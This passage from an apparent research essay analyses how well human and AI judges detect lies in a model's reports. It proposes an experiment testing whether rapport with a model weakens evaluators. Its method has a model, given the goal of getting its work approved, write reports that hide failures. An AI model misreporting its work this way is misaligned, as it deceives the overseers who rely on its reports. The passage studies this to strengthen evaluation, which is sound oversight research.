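When every judge tends to believe what they are told, requiring two of them to be suspicious makes the team even more trusting. A majority vote therefore catches fewer lies than one judge working alone.

| Rule for flagging an answer | Lies caught | Truths flagged | Sensitivity (d′), to the nearest 0.05 |
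|---|---|---|---|
| One judge decides | 35% | 26% | 0.25 |
| At least two of three judges flag it | 28% | 17% | 0.40 |
| Any of three judges flags it | 73% | 59% | 0.35 |
| The judges' average suspicion passes a threshold | 42% | 26% | 0.45 |

The last rule averages three independent 0-to-10 ratings, which multiplies sensitivity by √3 because random errors partly cancel. The team can then choose any threshold, and the table uses the one that flags the same share of truths as a single judge does.

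None of these rules makes a flag strong evidence when lies are rare. If 5% of 2,000 answers are lies, investigating every answer that at least one of the three judges flagged means checking 73 lies and about 1,130 truths. Checking the same number of answers at random would find about 60 lies. The judges find only 13 more because, with such low sensitivity, they learn little from reading the answers. Their flags can help evaluators decide which logs to open first, but shouldn't be used alone to determine whether the model lied.

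Levine found that the same speakers tend to fool everyone, so real judges will also be less independent than the example assumes. If the three judges always agreed, every voting rule in the table would perform the same as a single judge. Having judges record their verdicts before conferring prevents them from copying each other, but the same text can still mislead all of them.

AI judges have a similar problem. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that many of the evaluators of that model came from its own model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Giving judges different evidence may help more than adding judges. One judge could read the transcript, another could compare the model's answers across repeated sessions, and a third could see only the model's claims and the logs.

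### The missing experiment

Most of the protocol would be useful even if rapport were harmless. The case for paying a second person to judge every transcript depends more on how much harm rapport does. Measuring that harm requires an experiment that randomly assigns evaluators to build rapport with a model or to have a neutral conversation, then tests how well they detect known lies.

All evaluators could begin by working with the model on the same hour-long task. In the rapport group, the model would respond to personal details, adapt to the evaluator's style and be friendly about the work. In the neutral group, it would give the same help politely and plainly. Both groups would see the same number of answers they could confirm were true, so that they became similarly familiar with the model. After the hour, and before any questions about honesty, the evaluators would rate how connected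 they felt to the model.

Each evaluator would then judge 20 reports from the model, ten true and ten deceptive. To obtain the deceptive ones, the researchers could give the model the goal of getting its work approved, compare its reports with the logs, and keep those that hid a failure. Both groups would read identically worded reports. Otherwise the friendly model might write more convincing lies, and the researchers couldn't distinguish that from a change in the evaluators.

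Two additions would make the result more useful for designing evaluations:

- A third group could read the rapport group's conversations before judging the same reports. If these readers were as trusting as the people who took part, giving the verdict to a separate judge would offer little protection.
- Evaluators could have access to the logs for half of the reports. Street's adaptive account predicts that rapport will matter most for the reports they can't check.

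The number of evaluators depends on how large an effect the researchers want to detect. Suppose rapport lowers the lie-catch rate from p₁ = 0.50 to p₂ = 0.35, as in the invented example. The average of the two, written p̄, is 0.425. The number of independent judgements of lies needed in each group is

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

which comes to about 170. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% limit on false positives, and the 0.84 gives the experiment 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real.

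Ten judgements by one person are not independent, because a trusting evaluator will tend to miss many of the lies. If the correlation between one evaluator's judgements is 0.05, the researchers must multiply the sample size by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.05, or 1.45. Each group then needs about 250 judgements of lies, or 25 evaluators. The 0.05 is an assumption, which the researchers should check in a pilot study. At a correlation of 0.20, each group would need about 48 evaluators.

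An experiment of this size could show that evaluators catch fewer lies after building rapport, but probably not whether they had lost sensitivity. To detect a fall in d′ from 0.25 to zero with the same power, each group would need roughly 780 judgements of lies and as many of truths, even if the judgements were all independent. Detecting a shift in response bias as large as the one in the invented example would take only about 90 of each.

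The researchers would need fewer judgements if they chose reports with better clues, because evaluators' sensitivity would start higher and could fall further. If d′ were 1 in the neutral group, about 210 independent judgements of each kind per group would be enough to detect a fall to 0.5.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes an evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro that measured the model's use of manipulative cues and its effect on people's attitudes and behaviour. Google DeepMind (2026) has published all the materials needed to repeat such studies with human participants. To also measure how well people detect deception, researchers would have to add an honest model for comparison and ask participants whether each answer was deceptive.

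Google DeepMind cautions that behaviour in its controlled study doesn't necessarily predict behaviour in the real world. The same caution would apply here, since an hour of arranged friendliness may not resemble weeks of working with a model. Researchers could bring some evaluators back every day for a month and test them on new reports each week. This would show whether any effect of rapport fades, as the feeling of connection did in Kirk and colleagues' trial, or grows, as attachment did.
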